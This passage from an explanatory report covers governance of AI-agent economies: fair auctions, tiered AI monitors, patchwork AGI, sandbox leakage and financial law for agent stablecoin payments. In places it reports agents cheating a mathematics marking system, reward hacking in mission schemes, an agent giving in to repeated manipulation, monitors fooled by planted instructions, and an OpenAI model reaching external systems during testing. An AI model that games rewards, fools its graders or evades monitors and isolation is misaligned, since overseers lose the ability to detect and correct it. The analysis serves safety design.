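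This always happens when bids are honest. Let B be each bidder's budget, P the amount Ben paid and W the value to Ana of what he won. Ben's result is worth W + B − P to her. He outbid her on everything he won, so P is at least W, and his result is worth at most B to her. Her own result is worth B, so she doesn't prefer his. The argument depends on equal budgets. If Ben had started with 200 credits, he would have had 130 left, and his result would have been worth 170 to Ana, more than her own.

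Dworkin wanted people's shares to depend on what they cared about rather than on what they happened to start with. A fair allocation may produce less total benefit than the greatest available, and the "price of fairness" is the difference. Here it is zero, because each resource went to the person who valued it most, for a total of 130. Reserving the priority slot for Ana would reduce the total to 115, so the price of fairness would be 15.

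### When one agent bids better

Agents with equal budgets can differ in skill. If Ana's agent predicts that Ben's will bid 30 for the dataset, it can bid 31 instead of 60. Ana then ends up with a total of 129, while Ben still has 100. Yet the auction passes the envy test, because Ana's dataset and her 69 leftover credits are worth only 99 to Ben. Ana also enters the next auction with 69 credits to Ben's 30. Tomašev and colleagues envisage issuing new credits from time to time, but Ana would keep her lead unless the old ones expired.

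The test can also miss a worse failure. Suppose Ben's agent misjudges what he wants and bids only 20 for the computing time, which is really worth 40 to him. Ana's agent wins it for 21 and the dataset for 31, leaving her with 48 credits. Ben gets the priority slot and keeps 70 credits, a result worth 100 to him. His agent values Ana's result at 30 + 20 + 48 = 98, so by its valuation Ben has no reason for envy, but Ana's result is actually worth 118 to him. The paper would allow the test to use either the users' valuations or their agents', and this auction passes only if it uses the agents'.

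Charging the winner the second-highest bid would help with the first problem, because an agent bidding for a single item could then gain nothing by bidding dishonestly. Ana would pay 30 for the dataset and Ben 40 for his two resources, and each would end up with a total of 130. But no payment rule can correct an agent that lacks accurate information about what its user wants.

Tomašev and colleagues concede that more capable agents may bid more cleverly and make better use of what they win, which would make a fair outcome unlikely. They suggest asking the user to approve high bids, which might have alerted Ben if his agent had explained the alternatives. They also expect agents to bargain so often that small advantages add up. Opus's advantage over Haiku in Project Deal, which participants barely noticed, makes this worry more credible. People who lack an agent or do not want one would need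 another way to be represented.

Economists call this kind of work mechanism design, which means choosing rules so that self-interested participants produce a good result. *Summary of a new DeepMind paper*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, called the agent economy perhaps the most important problem of this type and said it would be a shame if economists neglected it.

### Paying agents to pursue a mission

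The designers of a currency can also decide which activities earn it. Tomašev and colleagues adapt the economist Mariana Mazzucato's idea of a mission economy, in which public policy directs markets towards a goal such as cutting pollution. One of their proposed trials would optimise the energy grid of a university campus.

The university might pay one credit for every kilowatt-hour that an agent shifted away from the evening peak. An agent managing car chargers could buy a forecast from a second agent, which had bought weather data from a third. If the forecast helped, under the paper's proposal credit would flow back along the chain, so that each agent earned according to its contribution. Those contributions are hard to work out when the agents' work overlaps.

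The agents might also earn credits without helping. A charging agent could raise its evening use for a week and then collect credits for returning it to normal. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge this danger, called reward hacking, and call for careful design of goals and rewards. They also list five criticisms of mission-based policy among humans: it oversimplifies goals, relies too much on direction from above, involves too narrow a range of people, favours chosen winners and has unintended consequences.

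Google DeepMind proposes choosing missions by consensus, rewarding results instead of particular technologies, and adjusting the rewards as problems appear. Adjusting rewards may conflict with choosing by consensus, because an operator can change a reward within minutes, while a democratic decision may take months. Somebody would need authority to make changes in the meantime.

### Credentials that a buyer can check

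If a scheme gives everyone 100 credits, one person could claim 5,000 by posing as 50 people. The clusters of linked wallets on Base show that this is a practical concern. To prevent this, Tomašev and colleagues propose requiring proof of personhood, a credential showing that an account belongs to a unique human. BrightID bases this proof on a person's connections to people it has already verified, while Worldcoin uses an iris scan.

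For an agent's track record, they propose verifiable credentials, the digital equivalent of licences and certificates. A marketplace might issue one to a seller's agent like this:

1. The marketplace signs a statement that the agent has completed 1,000 sales.
2. The agent stores the statement and shows it to a possible buyer.
3. The buyer's agent checks the signature and decides whether it trusts the marketplace.

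Each agent would also have a decentralised identifier, a name linked to cryptographic keys that the agent or its owner controls. An agent with a brief task could use a disposable identifier, while a company's long-running agent could have one anchored to the Bitcoin blockchain.

These credentials would improve on the ERC-8004 ratings, because almost any of those ratings could come from an anonymous wallet. A buyer could ignore credentials from issuers it did not know, and regulators could revoke the credentials of an agent that broke the rules. But a credential's signature proves only who issued it, so a dishonest marketplace could certify 1,000 sales between linked wallets and its credential would still pass the signature check.

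Proof of personhood does not necessarily provide attribution either. It can show that an account belongs to one human without revealing which one, which protects privacy but does not help an investigator who needs a name. Somebody would have to keep a record linking the account to the person. Tomašev and colleagues say the law might go as far as banning transactions with unregistered agents, which would also be one way to overcome the collective-action problem.

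### Monitors, holds and human experts

Because agents act too fast for people to review each decision, the paper proposes oversight in three tiers:

1. AI monitors watch the market in real time, enforce basic rules, and flag signs of fraud, manipulation or wider danger.
2. Automated adjudicators examine the flagged cases. They can put a temporary hold on an account or transaction while they gather evidence.
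3. Human experts decide the cases that are most complex, unfamiliar or serious.

Suppose an agent buys the same one-cent page 5,000 times in a minute. A monitor flags the purchases, and an adjudicator freezes the agent's account and collects its instructions and messages. If these records show that somebody planted a command on a website, a person could decide who should bear the $50 loss, or leave such a small case to the software.

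The amount of work left for people depends on error rates that the paper does not estimate. If monitors flagged one in 1,000 of the roughly 313,000 daily payments that Bitquery counted on Base, and adjudicators settled 90% of those cases, people would receive about 31 cases a day. At 100 times the payment volume, they would receive more than 3,000.

Someone must also have the power to impose a hold. The issuer of an agent currency could have that power from the start, whereas only Circle can freeze the USDC once an x402 payment has settled. A mistaken hold could itself do damage if other agents were waiting for the frozen money. Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, a call for research that cites the paper, also invites work on gentler controls, such as limits on how fast agents may act. It mentions circuit breakers too, which halt activity automatically when a system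 becomes unstable.

When something goes wrong, the cause might be the AI model, the software around it, bad input, a malicious user, an attack by another agent, a faulty safeguard or the way several agents interacted. If a group of agents caused the harm together, Tomašev and colleagues suggest treating the group as a single accountable entity, rather like a corporation. But a group of agents with unrelated owners might lack the directors and assets that a corporation has, and the law would still have to decide which owners should pay.

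### What a tamper-proof record can miss

All three tiers would rely on records that nobody could alter and on standardized audit trails that investigators could interpret. The audit trails would include the reasons for payments, which x402's ledger lacks. The record may still not reveal the rule that produced a payment.

Lei and Lei (2026), in *Mechanism-Implementation Divergence in a Deployed LLM Agent Economy*, studied AITRAP, a platform where 22 agents earn credits for adding steps to shared chains of reasoning. In October 2026, the platform announced a tenfold reward, or 200 credits, for work that other agents continued. The code paid a bonus close to that, 180 credits, but with added requirements. The work had to meet four conditions meant to prevent abuse, and the agent that continued it had to have its own work continued by another. Of 354 candidates for the bonus, 36 received it.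 Another 17 seemed to qualify but received nothing, for reasons Lei and Lei could not establish.

By late November, the payment records showed a flat 100 credits for every type of step, while the published rules still listed different amounts for each. An overseer who relied on those rules would have misunderstood the agents' incentives. This is one small platform, created by the first author. Still, the records did help, because only an analysis of hundreds of cases revealed the hidden condition. An auditor would need the code and its past versions as well as the payment records.

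Conversations between agents can be just as incomplete a record of economic activity, so a monitor that read only their messages would miss some of it. *AI Agent Economics* notes that a short software command can redistribute resources or shut an agent out of production without any economic language.

### Monitors with the same weaknesses

Two independent monitors that each miss 10% of frauds would together miss only 1%, but if both run on the same AI model and miss the same frauds, they would still miss 10%. A monitor that shares a model with the agents it watches has a similar weakness, since a planted instruction that fools an agent may also fool the monitor reading its messages. Human experts would not catch the missed frauds, because they would see only the cases that the software passed on.

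Agents that run on the same model may not share every fault. In Google DeepMind's mathematics experiment, some agents objected to cheating by others that ran on the same model. But most agents never noticed the cheating, and Clark reports that some of those that cheated had been reluctant until competitive pressure changed their behaviour. A monitor with no stake in the results would avoid that pressure.

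Monitors may also give in to persistent pressure. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), which cites the DeepMind paper, describes an agent that resisted 12 consecutive manipulation attempts, then complied under sustained emotional pressure. It concludes that better models and better individual agents cannot fix such failures alone, and argues for a separation of powers between agents. If only a written instruction keeps an agent in its role, a manipulated agent can exceed that role, so the system itself should prevent this. For the three tiers, this might mean that a monitor could flag an account but had no technical means to release one.

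Tomašev and colleagues list faulty safeguards among the possible causes of harm and say that AI overseers cannot be effective on their own. They propose a wider framework of law, credentials and human review, but do not explain how to keep the monitors' failures independent of one another. Using different models, enforcing simple limits with fixed rules, and having people check a random sample of unflagged cases would each help. The random checks would also give an estimate of how much the monitors were missing.

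### The nearest things to a pilot

Tomašev and colleagues ask for supervised trials before anyone adopts their ideas widely. Besides the campus grid, they suggest managing a city's delivery vehicles or allocating water in a farming district. By early December 2026, no trial had combined an agent currency, equal budgets and tiered oversight, but several projects were preparing to test parts of the proposal.

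The closest project to the proposed sandbox economy is the Arena, from Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA's *Scaling Trust* describes a physical space in the UK where agents will run organisations in a small economy, making payments, operating machines and selling real products. Other teams will earn rewards for finding weaknesses. In the proposal's terms, this economy would be intentional, and permeable because its products are real. The Arena's launch has slipped from October 2026 to early 2027.

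ARIA's *Request for Proposal* (2026) sets out a plan to score agents on completing tasks and on obeying security policies, such as not leaking data. The results, including transcripts, would eventually be public. A safety committee would give independent opinions, a weaker power than halting a trial. The plan explicitly did not guarantee equal computing budgets, so the Arena may reveal a good deal about attacks on agents but much less about Dworkin's auction.

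Hong Kong's financial regulators are testing agents inside existing firms. According to the Hong Kong Monetary Authority's *First cohort of GenA.I. Sandbox++*, they chose 36 projects in August 2026, including some on payments and insurance claims, and technical trials are due to start by the end of the year. Some projects will examine how one AI system can oversee another's actions, as in the first tier of the DeepMind proposal. The telecoms company HKT will work on identifiers and verifiable credentials that tie each agent to a verified person or business, according to Champa Meuanglao's *HKT to participate in GenA.I. Sandbox++ to develop AI Agent identity verification*. These would help trace an agent's actions to whoever is behind it, which proof of personhood can fail to do. A separate Hong Kong project, SAGE, began in November to study agents' authority and payments between machines,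 but EconoTimes' *Hong Kong Launches Project SAGE to Study AI Agents in Finance* (2026) reports no live service.

More test markets may follow. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announced up to $10 million in grants, with Schmidt Sciences, ARIA and others, for work that includes virtual marketplaces and ways to monitor groups of agents. The company acknowledged that researchers still lacked tools to predict, measure and monitor sudden changes in how such groups behave. The first tier of DeepMind's sandbox proposal would need those tools.

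## Insulated agent markets as a safety measure

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev and colleagues wanted to insulate the agent economy so that a crash inside it would not spread beyond it. Their *Distributional AGI Safety* (December 2025, revised 2026) gives insulation a second purpose, to contain the abilities of a group of agents that could become far more capable than any of its members.

Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people do on a computer. Safety research has mostly assumed that AGI would arrive as a single model, which its developer could test before release. Under the "patchwork" hypothesis, AGI could appear first in a group of agents, none of which is an AGI on its own.

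### A financial analysis in pieces

The paper's example is a financial report that is beyond any one of the agents involved:

1. Agent A takes the request and divides up the work.
2. Agent B searches for market news and company filings.
3. Agent C, which specialises in reading documents, extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings.
4. Agent D, which can run code, uses the figures and the news to analyse trends.
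5. Agent A combines the results into a report.

The group can do financial analysis, which no member can do alone. If A can also hire agents that draft contracts, design experiments or write software, each one adds a skill to the group. With enough specialists for hire, and an agent skilled at choosing among them, the group might handle almost any task.

The hypothesis rests partly on the strongest models being too expensive for many jobs, which gives companies a reason to connect cheap specialists instead. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) also says that many tasks are already not worth the price of Claude Fable 5.2.

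General ability could build up this way without anyone noticing. The company behind B would test its search agent, the company behind C would test its document reader, and both might pass. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, warns that agents that are safe individually do not necessarily form a safe system. It recommends testing the assembled group over many rounds, but nobody assembles a patchwork on purpose, so nobody has an obvious occasion to test it. The group's abilities could also change abruptly. If a job needs 20 skills and only 19 are for sale, the group fails. It may succeed on the day somebody lists the last one, and the payment ledger would show nothing unusual that day.

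### Four layers of defence

The paper proposes a market with four layers of protection:

| Layer | Examples | What it is meant to catch |
|---|---|---|
| Market design | Controlled channels in and out, verified owners, deposits that misbehaving agents lose, automatic halts | Dangerous group behaviour, even if each agent works as intended |
| Baseline agent safety | Tests of resistance to manipulation, a reliable off switch, a separate sandbox for each agent | Unsafe agents, before they join and at regular retests |
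| Monitoring and oversight | Live risk indicators, independent human investigators, staged attacks | Failures that the market's rules did not anticipate |
| Regulation | Liability, compulsory insurance, limits on concentrated computing power, international agreements | Harm that the market's operator cannot or will not prevent |

Under these rules, each of the four agents would register a role, such as data analyst or code executor, and an owner with a verified legal identity. The agent's role would determine which tools and data it could use. Barriers inside the market would also separate roles that are risky in combination. For example, D, which runs code, could call an agent with access to sensitive databases only through a slower, monitored gateway.

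Prices are also part of the market's design. An agent that fills a shared database with near-copies of existing entries makes the database harder for others to search, so the paper suggests charging more for redundant entries. Safety checks make careful agents slower and more expensive than careless ones. To offset this, the paper proposes a safety certificate that buyers would pay extra for.

Strict rules can leave participants in an agent market worse off without making the market safer. Aiersilan and Savitt (2026), in *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated agent markets in seven scenarios, running each five times. Strict governance cut the participants' total welfare by more than 40% and did not improve safety. Real markets may respond differently, but an operator would need to test its rules before assuming that stricter ones were safer.

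### Gates on data and actions

Insulation controls what enters and leaves a market. On the open web, agent B could read any page, including one with planted instructions. In the insulated market, it would have to request filings through a vetted gateway that reaches only approved sources.

A person would have to approve any action that affects the outside world, such as D running code on a company's live systems, A buying shares based on the report, or A emailing the report to investors. People would have more to review than under the proposal in *Virtual Agent Economies*, where software would pass only the hardest cases to them.

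Full insulation would offer the most protection, but agents that never deal with the real economy may reveal little about how they would behave in it. The paper therefore argues for a permeable sandbox whose designers define, monitor and control every channel in and out. It recommends starting with narrow uses that are easy to control.

### Warning signs in the graph of interactions

A monitor could draw the market as a graph, with a point for each agent and a line between any two that exchange messages, work or money. The paper recommends looking for clusters of agents that are settling into a stable "intelligence core", and for sudden jumps in a group's ability to solve problems, especially if the group is acquiring resources and coordinating more closely. Other possible signs are a surge in new agents or tools and one group taking an unusual share of the computing power.

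The simplest measure of group ability is the gap between the group's success rate and that of its best member:

gain = p(group) − max(p(A), p(B), p(C), p(D))

This comparison is misleading if the group uses more computing. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, gives an example based on tests by Choi and colleagues. A single attempt by one model was right 67.0% of the time, compared with 71.5% for a debate among five agents and 74.7% for a majority vote among five separate attempts with no discussion. A monitor that compared the debate with a single attempt would report a new group ability, even though the agents would have done better without talking.

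Some gains do depend on the group. Suppose three agents each know one secret digit, 0 or 1, and have to say whether the sum of all three is odd. Any one or two of them can only guess, however much computing they use, but all three together can always answer correctly. To tell this kind of gain from the effect of extra computing, an observer has to know what information each agent had.

Results may also jump without the agents becoming more capable. In Google DeepMind's mathematics experiment, the number of problems marked as solved jumped because agents were sharing a way to fool the marking system. A monitor would still have been right to raise an alarm.

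Dense clusters are an unreliable sign for a different reason. If n agents have m linked pairs among them, a standard measure of density is:

d = 2m / (n(n − 1))

Density is the share of possible links between agents that actually exist, so it equals 1 if every agent deals with every other. But if A hires 50 specialists that deal only with A, there are 50 links out of a possible 1,275, and the density is about 0.04. The group could have 50 skills and still have the same pattern of links as a shop with 50 suppliers. A search for dense clusters could therefore miss the kind of group in the paper's own example.

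Real agent networks tend to have hubs. *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (2026) examined a social platform with 1.6 million registered agents, about 174,000 of them active, and found that their interactions formed stars around a few hubs instead of cohesive groups. x402 payments also form stars. The study argues that this structure limits what agents can achieve collectively. That would be reassuring, but the argument concerns ideas that spread through close-knit groups, and specialists hired by a coordinator do not need to know one another.

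The paper accepts that methods built for human social networks need adapting, and that monitors should track how agents' skills complement one another. An observer would need at least:

- the sender, recipient, time and content of each message or task
- identities that link an agent to its copies, replacements and sub-agents
- the money, computing, tools and private data each agent used
- independently checked results for the group and for its members, with comparable computing
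- a record of normal behaviour to compare against.

A payment ledger supplies only a small part of this. Even a record of normal behaviour is hard to keep, because agents drift as they interact. According to *Control Charts for Multi-agent Systems* (2026), this drift makes a fixed baseline useless. A baseline that moves with the agents can still reveal a sudden jump, but it may treat a slow increase as normal. The paper also recommends keeping alarm thresholds hidden and changeable, since agents might learn to stay just below a fixed one.

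Reid and colleagues point out that analysing the graph requires a platform operator that sits between the agents, and that the infrastructure to do this in open environments "does not currently exist". No single operator can halt a failure that spreads across several platforms. The warning signs would therefore be easiest to compute inside a market built for safety, but an accidental patchwork is more likely to form outside one.

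### The leakage problem

The market has economic value only if its agents can affect the world outside, but any channel that lets them do this could also let a dangerous capability out. The paper calls this the leakage problem. The financial report is useful because investors act on it, so a group of agents could use it to influence them. Code that the group writes for a customer could contain something harmful, and the customer would take it out of the sandbox.

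Closing one channel does not solve the problem if the others remain useful. Under a rule against sending code, the group might still be able to send instructions for writing it. Designers can narrow the channels, for example by letting A send only a table of figures, but each restriction also removes some of what customers were paying for.

Barriers can also fail outright. An unreleased OpenAI model reached external systems during internal testing in 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company then strengthened its isolation and paused some training.

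### People at the exit

Human approval is the main safeguard on outgoing actions, and it is slow. Ten reviewers working eight hours a day and spending five minutes on each action could check 960 a day. If the agents produced 10,000 a day, most would have to wait, or the reviewers would have less than 30 seconds for each.

People may also stop paying attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers using the company's coding agent. At some point in each session, the company replaced a routine permission request on screen with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers refused it, while an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

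Anthropic was making the case for its automated check, and the testers had less to lose than real users because they weren't working on their own projects. But real users also approve 97% of individual requests. They reject 39% of the agent's plans, which suggests that people review a whole job more carefully than each step. A market might therefore ask a reviewer to approve the purpose, spending and recipients of the financial report together. However, many of the rejected plans were probably unhelpful rather than harmful, and a harmful step may not appear in the plan.

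Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum workload for each reviewer and slowing or pausing low-priority agents when cases exceed it. They also suggest planting known errors to measure how many the reviewers catch. These steps would make approval more meaningful but reduce the speed that attracts people to agents. The steps might still not be enough against a very capable group of agents, which Reid and colleagues say could try to overwhelm or manipulate its reviewers.

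### Layers that fail together

Like the monitors in *Virtual Agent Economies*, the four layers add protection only if they fail in different cases. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) calculate that ten safeguards, each with a 10% failure rate, would all fail in one case in ten billion if their failures were independent, but in one case in ten if their failures always coincided.

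Anthropic's figures give a rough test of whether two real safeguards fail independently. The automated check missed 116 of the dangerous commands. People caught 13.6% of dangerous commands overall, so they would have caught about 16 of those 116 if their failures had been unrelated to the software's, but they caught only six. Human review therefore added even less than its overall catch rate suggests, probably because some commands were hard for both people and software to recognise.

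Using AI for several layers could make this worse. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which examines software that AI models build, defend and test, cites evidence that models' errors become more correlated as they become more capable, and that AI judges favour models that resemble them. Better models could therefore make each layer more reliable but less independent of the others.

The paper's layers also depend on identity, because reputation scores, forfeited deposits, graph analysis and legal liability all require knowing which agents belong to whom. Reid and colleagues report that researchers could find only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for agents. Those figures imply an average of roughly 88 agents per owner. If one owner could enter the market under that many names, all four safeguards would weaken. The paper would require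 each agent to have a verified legal owner before entering, which would help, but it also warns that anyone who captured the central infrastructure could disable the safeguards or turn them against others.

Multiplying the safeguards' failure rates together would overstate the protection even if they failed independently. The calculation assumes that each safeguard could prevent the harm alone, but liability and insurance pay out mainly after harm has happened, and market design works only if most agents meet the baseline. Dung and Mai argue that a less reliable safeguard can be more useful than a more reliable one if it fails for different reasons from the others. In an agent market, a fixed cap on a group's computing power might be such a safeguard, because it does not depend on a human or AI recognising a dangerous message.

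### If one model can do the whole job

The patchwork hypothesis is most plausible if single agents have large gaps in their abilities. The paper assumed that a single agent could manage tasks of about three hours. By November 2026, the best public models succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Mollick calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI. If A can read the filings and run the code itself, it has little reason to hire C and D.

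Groups of agents also have less of an advantage than early results suggested. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) found that single agents matched or beat groups on multi-step questions when both had the same thinking budget. Across nine studies, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found that groups scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average than single-agent methods that used repeated sampling or a matched budget. In tests of office software, *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) found that adding a separate planning agent helped weaker models a little but always cost more.

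The evidence is mixed. In *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026), debate scored 70.0% and a mixture of models scored 71.4%, compared with 68.7% for the best single-agent method at comparable computing budgets.

Discussion might help strong models less because more of their answers are already right. Suppose each round corrects a wrong agent with probability a and misleads a right one with probability b. Discussion then lowers accuracy whenever the agents start out right more often than a/(a + b). If a is 20% and b is 10%, that threshold is two-thirds, so discussion helps agents that are right 60% of the time and hurts agents that are right 80% of the time. Stronger models may also be harder to mislead, which would raise the threshold.

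Most of these tests, however, gave every agent the same information. The agents in a patchwork would differ in their data, tools and permissions. B might have access to a database of filings that A could not use, however intelligent A was. Such differences make a gain possible but don't guarantee one. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave agents different parts of the evidence, their debates scored worse than random guessing among the four possible answers. That experiment used one open-weight model, and stronger models might share evidence better.

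Single models also still have gaps in their abilities. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six leading models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of its employees. Because the strongest models remain expensive, companies will keep using cheaper ones for routine work.

Late-2026 progress therefore makes it less likely that AGI will appear first in a group of weak specialists, but it doesn't mean that groups will stop mattering. Specialists are becoming more capable too, and the paper's market is also meant to govern dealings among several AGIs. A single agent with general ability would be harder for this design to handle. It could do the whole financial analysis without hiring anyone, so the graph would show no cluster and no unusual trade. The market would then have to rely on the tests the agent took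 before joining and the checks on what it sent out.

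## How financial law reaches payments made by agents

Nobody yet runs an insulated market like the one Google DeepMind describes, so agents pay one another under ordinary financial law. Anti-money-laundering laws place most of their duties on intermediaries, the businesses that hold or move money for others. These businesses must identify their customers, keep records and report suspicious activity. Whether anyone knows who is behind an agent's payment therefore depends on which businesses the money passes through.

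### Who has to know whom

Suppose a company buys $1,000 of USDC for the agent that writes its market reports, and the agent spends it on Olostep's one-cent web pages. Up to five businesses may handle the money in the United States:

| Business | What it does | Main duties | Whom it must identify |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's exchange | Sells the USDC | Registration, records, reports of suspicious activity | The company |
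| Custodial wallet provider | Holds the agent's key | Same as the exchange | The company |
| Facilitator | Checks and submits each payment | Sanctions law; other duties unsettled | Possibly nobody |
| Stablecoin issuer | Runs the contract that moves the USDC | Freezing on a lawful order, plus duties to its own customers | Its direct customers, usually exchanges |
| Olostep's exchange | Turns the takings into dollars | Same as the first exchange | Olostep |

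Olostep has none of these duties, because it takes money only for its own service. The duties of the exchanges and the wallet provider depend on whether they meet the legal definition of a money transmitter. According to Mondaq's *Activating HTTP 402*, FinCEN, the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, uses the term for anyone in the business of "accepting and transmitting" cryptocurrency, unless an exemption applies.

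An investigator could trace a payment from Olostep's address back to the agent's wallet, and from there to the exchange that funded it. The exchange would have the company's name. Tracing takes longer if the money passed through several wallets first.

If the company keeps the wallet's key in the agent's own settings, the wallet is "unhosted" and the second row of the table no longer applies. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, calls payments between such wallets a "structural gap" because no business has a duty to report suspicious ones (FATF, 2026). In its survey, 58 of the 66 jurisdictions that rated the risk of these payments rated it high, but only 31 of 133 jurisdictions collected and assessed data on them.

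In October 2026, the US regulator FinCEN (2026) withdrew a 2020 proposal that would have narrowed the gap by making financial institutions verify and report certain transactions with unhosted wallets. The proposal would have required records only for transactions above $3,000, so it would not have covered the company's $1,000 deposit.

### The facilitator's uncertain status

Lawyers disagree less about what a facilitator does than about what to call it. Mondaq puts the issue as "who is doing what with customer value". FinCEN's 2019 guidance on cryptocurrency businesses offers four tests for wallet providers, which also make a useful check on facilitators:

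- **Who owns the money?** The company does, until the payment goes through.
- **Where is it?** It stays at the agent's address on the blockchain.
- **Does the owner deal directly with the blockchain?** No, because the facilitator submits the payment.
- **Does the intermediary have total independent control of the money?** No, because the agent's signature fixes the recipient and the amount.

Three of the four answers suggest that an ordinary x402 facilitator is not a money transmitter. But FinCEN wrote the tests for wallets and has not published a ruling that settles the matter for x402. The answers also depend on the service provided. A company that pools buyers' deposits, holds money in escrow or collects payments and passes them on to sellers looks much more like a transmitter. The intermediary that Hodge found routing agents' payments to AI services in mid-2026 may be such a company.

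State laws add to the uncertainty, because each state defines money transmission in its own way. Fenwick's *Is 2026 the Year of Agentic Payments?*, an analysis by a US law firm, lists these laws among the unsettled issues for companies in the field. In the European Union, the Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) makes transferring crypto-assets for clients a licensed service. A facilitator arguably does this, though MiCA's preamble excludes those who only validate transactions.

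US sanctions apply to an American facilitator even if it has no duty to learn its users' names. It may not process a payment for a sanctioned person, even unknowingly, so it has a reason to screen addresses.

### What a stablecoin issuer must be able to do

The issuer of the token has the strongest legal power over an x402 payment. The GENIUS Act, a US law passed in July 2025, regulates "payment stablecoins" and takes effect on 18 January 2027. USDC is an obvious candidate for that category, although as of April 2026 regulators had not determined which tokens would qualify.

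Under the Act, an issuer must be able to block, freeze and reject unlawful transactions. It must also obey any "lawful order", meaning an order from a federal court or agency to seize, freeze or destroy tokens or prevent their transfer. The order must identify the tokens or accounts with reasonable particularity and be open to challenge by the issuer.

*Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Anti-Money Laundering/Countering the Financing of Terrorism Program* (2026), a proposed rule from FinCEN and OFAC, the US sanctions office, explains how issuers freeze tokens. The issuer uses the token's contract to block a particular address, and whoever holds the key can no longer move the tokens held there. Some issuers can also destroy tokens at one address and issue the same amount at another, for example to repay a fraud victim.

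If Circle blocked the agent's address, every later x402 authorisation from it would fail, whether the facilitator cooperated or not.

The proposed rules require much less when it comes to identifying the payer. They divide a stablecoin's use into two markets. The primary market covers direct dealings with the issuer, such as buying new tokens or redeeming them for dollars. The secondary market covers everything else, and one of the rules' examples is a person paying a vendor from an unhosted wallet. The agent's purchase from Olostep is also a secondary market transaction.

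| Issuer's duty under the 2026 proposals | Primary market | Secondary market |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the customer | Yes | No |
| Report suspicious activity | Yes | No |
| Be able to block or freeze tokens | Yes | Yes |
| Apply sanctions controls | Yes | Yes |

The duties to report and to freeze come from the April proposal, summarised in FinCEN's *Fact Sheet* (2026), and the duty to identify customers comes from a separate proposal in June. According to Sanneh's *Treasury, agencies propose KYC rule for stablecoin issuers* (2026), Treasury and the banking agencies considered making issuers check everyone who holds their tokens, but provisionally rejected the idea as unfeasible.

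This is a reasonable judgement about cost, because Circle would otherwise have to identify the owner of every wallet that received a cent. But it means that the company with the most power to stop a payment has no duty to look for payments that need stopping. Circle will usually learn of them from sanctions lists, court orders, other businesses or its own voluntary monitoring.

The rules will also arrive in stages. In October 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued its final rule on issuers' reserves, redemption and custody. *OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework* (2026) reports that the OCC left money laundering and sanctions to a separate rule. Treasury proposed a rule on those subjects in April and wants it to take effect 12 months after the final version is issued, according to Morrison Foerster's *Treasury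 Proposes New AML/CFT and Sanctions Obligations for Payment Stablecoin Issuers*. On that timetable, a rule issued on the day the Act takes effect would not bind issuers until January 2028, although the Act's own requirements would already apply. Treasury has also proposed extending liability under the Act to exchanges, Sanneh reported in August in *Treasury stablecoin proposal casts broad compliance net* (2026).

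### The limits of freezing

A freeze works only while the money is still at the address. An agent with $5 can spend it long before a court considers the case. If the agent has already sent stolen money to Olostep in one-cent payments, the issuer could freeze Olostep's address, but this would also freeze the money honest customers have paid.

Criminals can also move to a token that nobody will freeze. FATF reports that after one issuer froze more than $29 million linked to a Cambodia-based financial group, the group launched its own dollar token and advertised it as impossible to freeze. An agent would struggle to spend such a token through x402, where nearly all sellers want USDC, but that protection would weaken if sellers began to accept other tokens.

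### The travel rule

FATF's "travel rule" requires a financial business that sends a transfer to give the receiving business details of the payer and the recipient. If the company's exchange sent USDC directly to Olostep's exchange, it would have to pass on both parties' names. The rule has much less effect if the USDC goes to an agent's unhosted wallet and then to a seller's, because neither wallet belongs to a business that must send or receive the information.

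In FATF's 2026 survey, 91 of 109 jurisdictions (83%) had passed the legislation needed for the rule, up from 73% a year earlier. But 55 of those 91 had not yet issued findings or taken any supervisory or enforcement action on it. FATF suggests this is because many of the laws are still new.

In the United States, the travel rule and a related recordkeeping rule apply to transfers of $3,000 or more. Regulators proposed lowering both thresholds to $250 for cross-border transfers but withdrew the plan in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal* (2026). Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan* reports that the six-year-old plan would also have applied the requirements to cryptocurrency. FinCEN's April proposal would apply the existing $3,000 rules to stablecoin issuers.

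The European Union is stricter. Its Transfer of Funds Regulation has applied to crypto-assets since the end of 2024 and has no minimum amount for transfers between licensed providers. When a customer moves more than €1,000 to or from an unhosted wallet, the provider must also check whether the customer owns or controls it. This check could be difficult for an agent with a sealed key, because the company that launched the agent may own the software but be unable to sign with its key. Like FATF's standard, the regulation does not cover transfers made without a provider.

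### 100,000 payments of one cent

The company's agent can make 100,000 purchases with its $1,000. None of them comes anywhere near a legal threshold:

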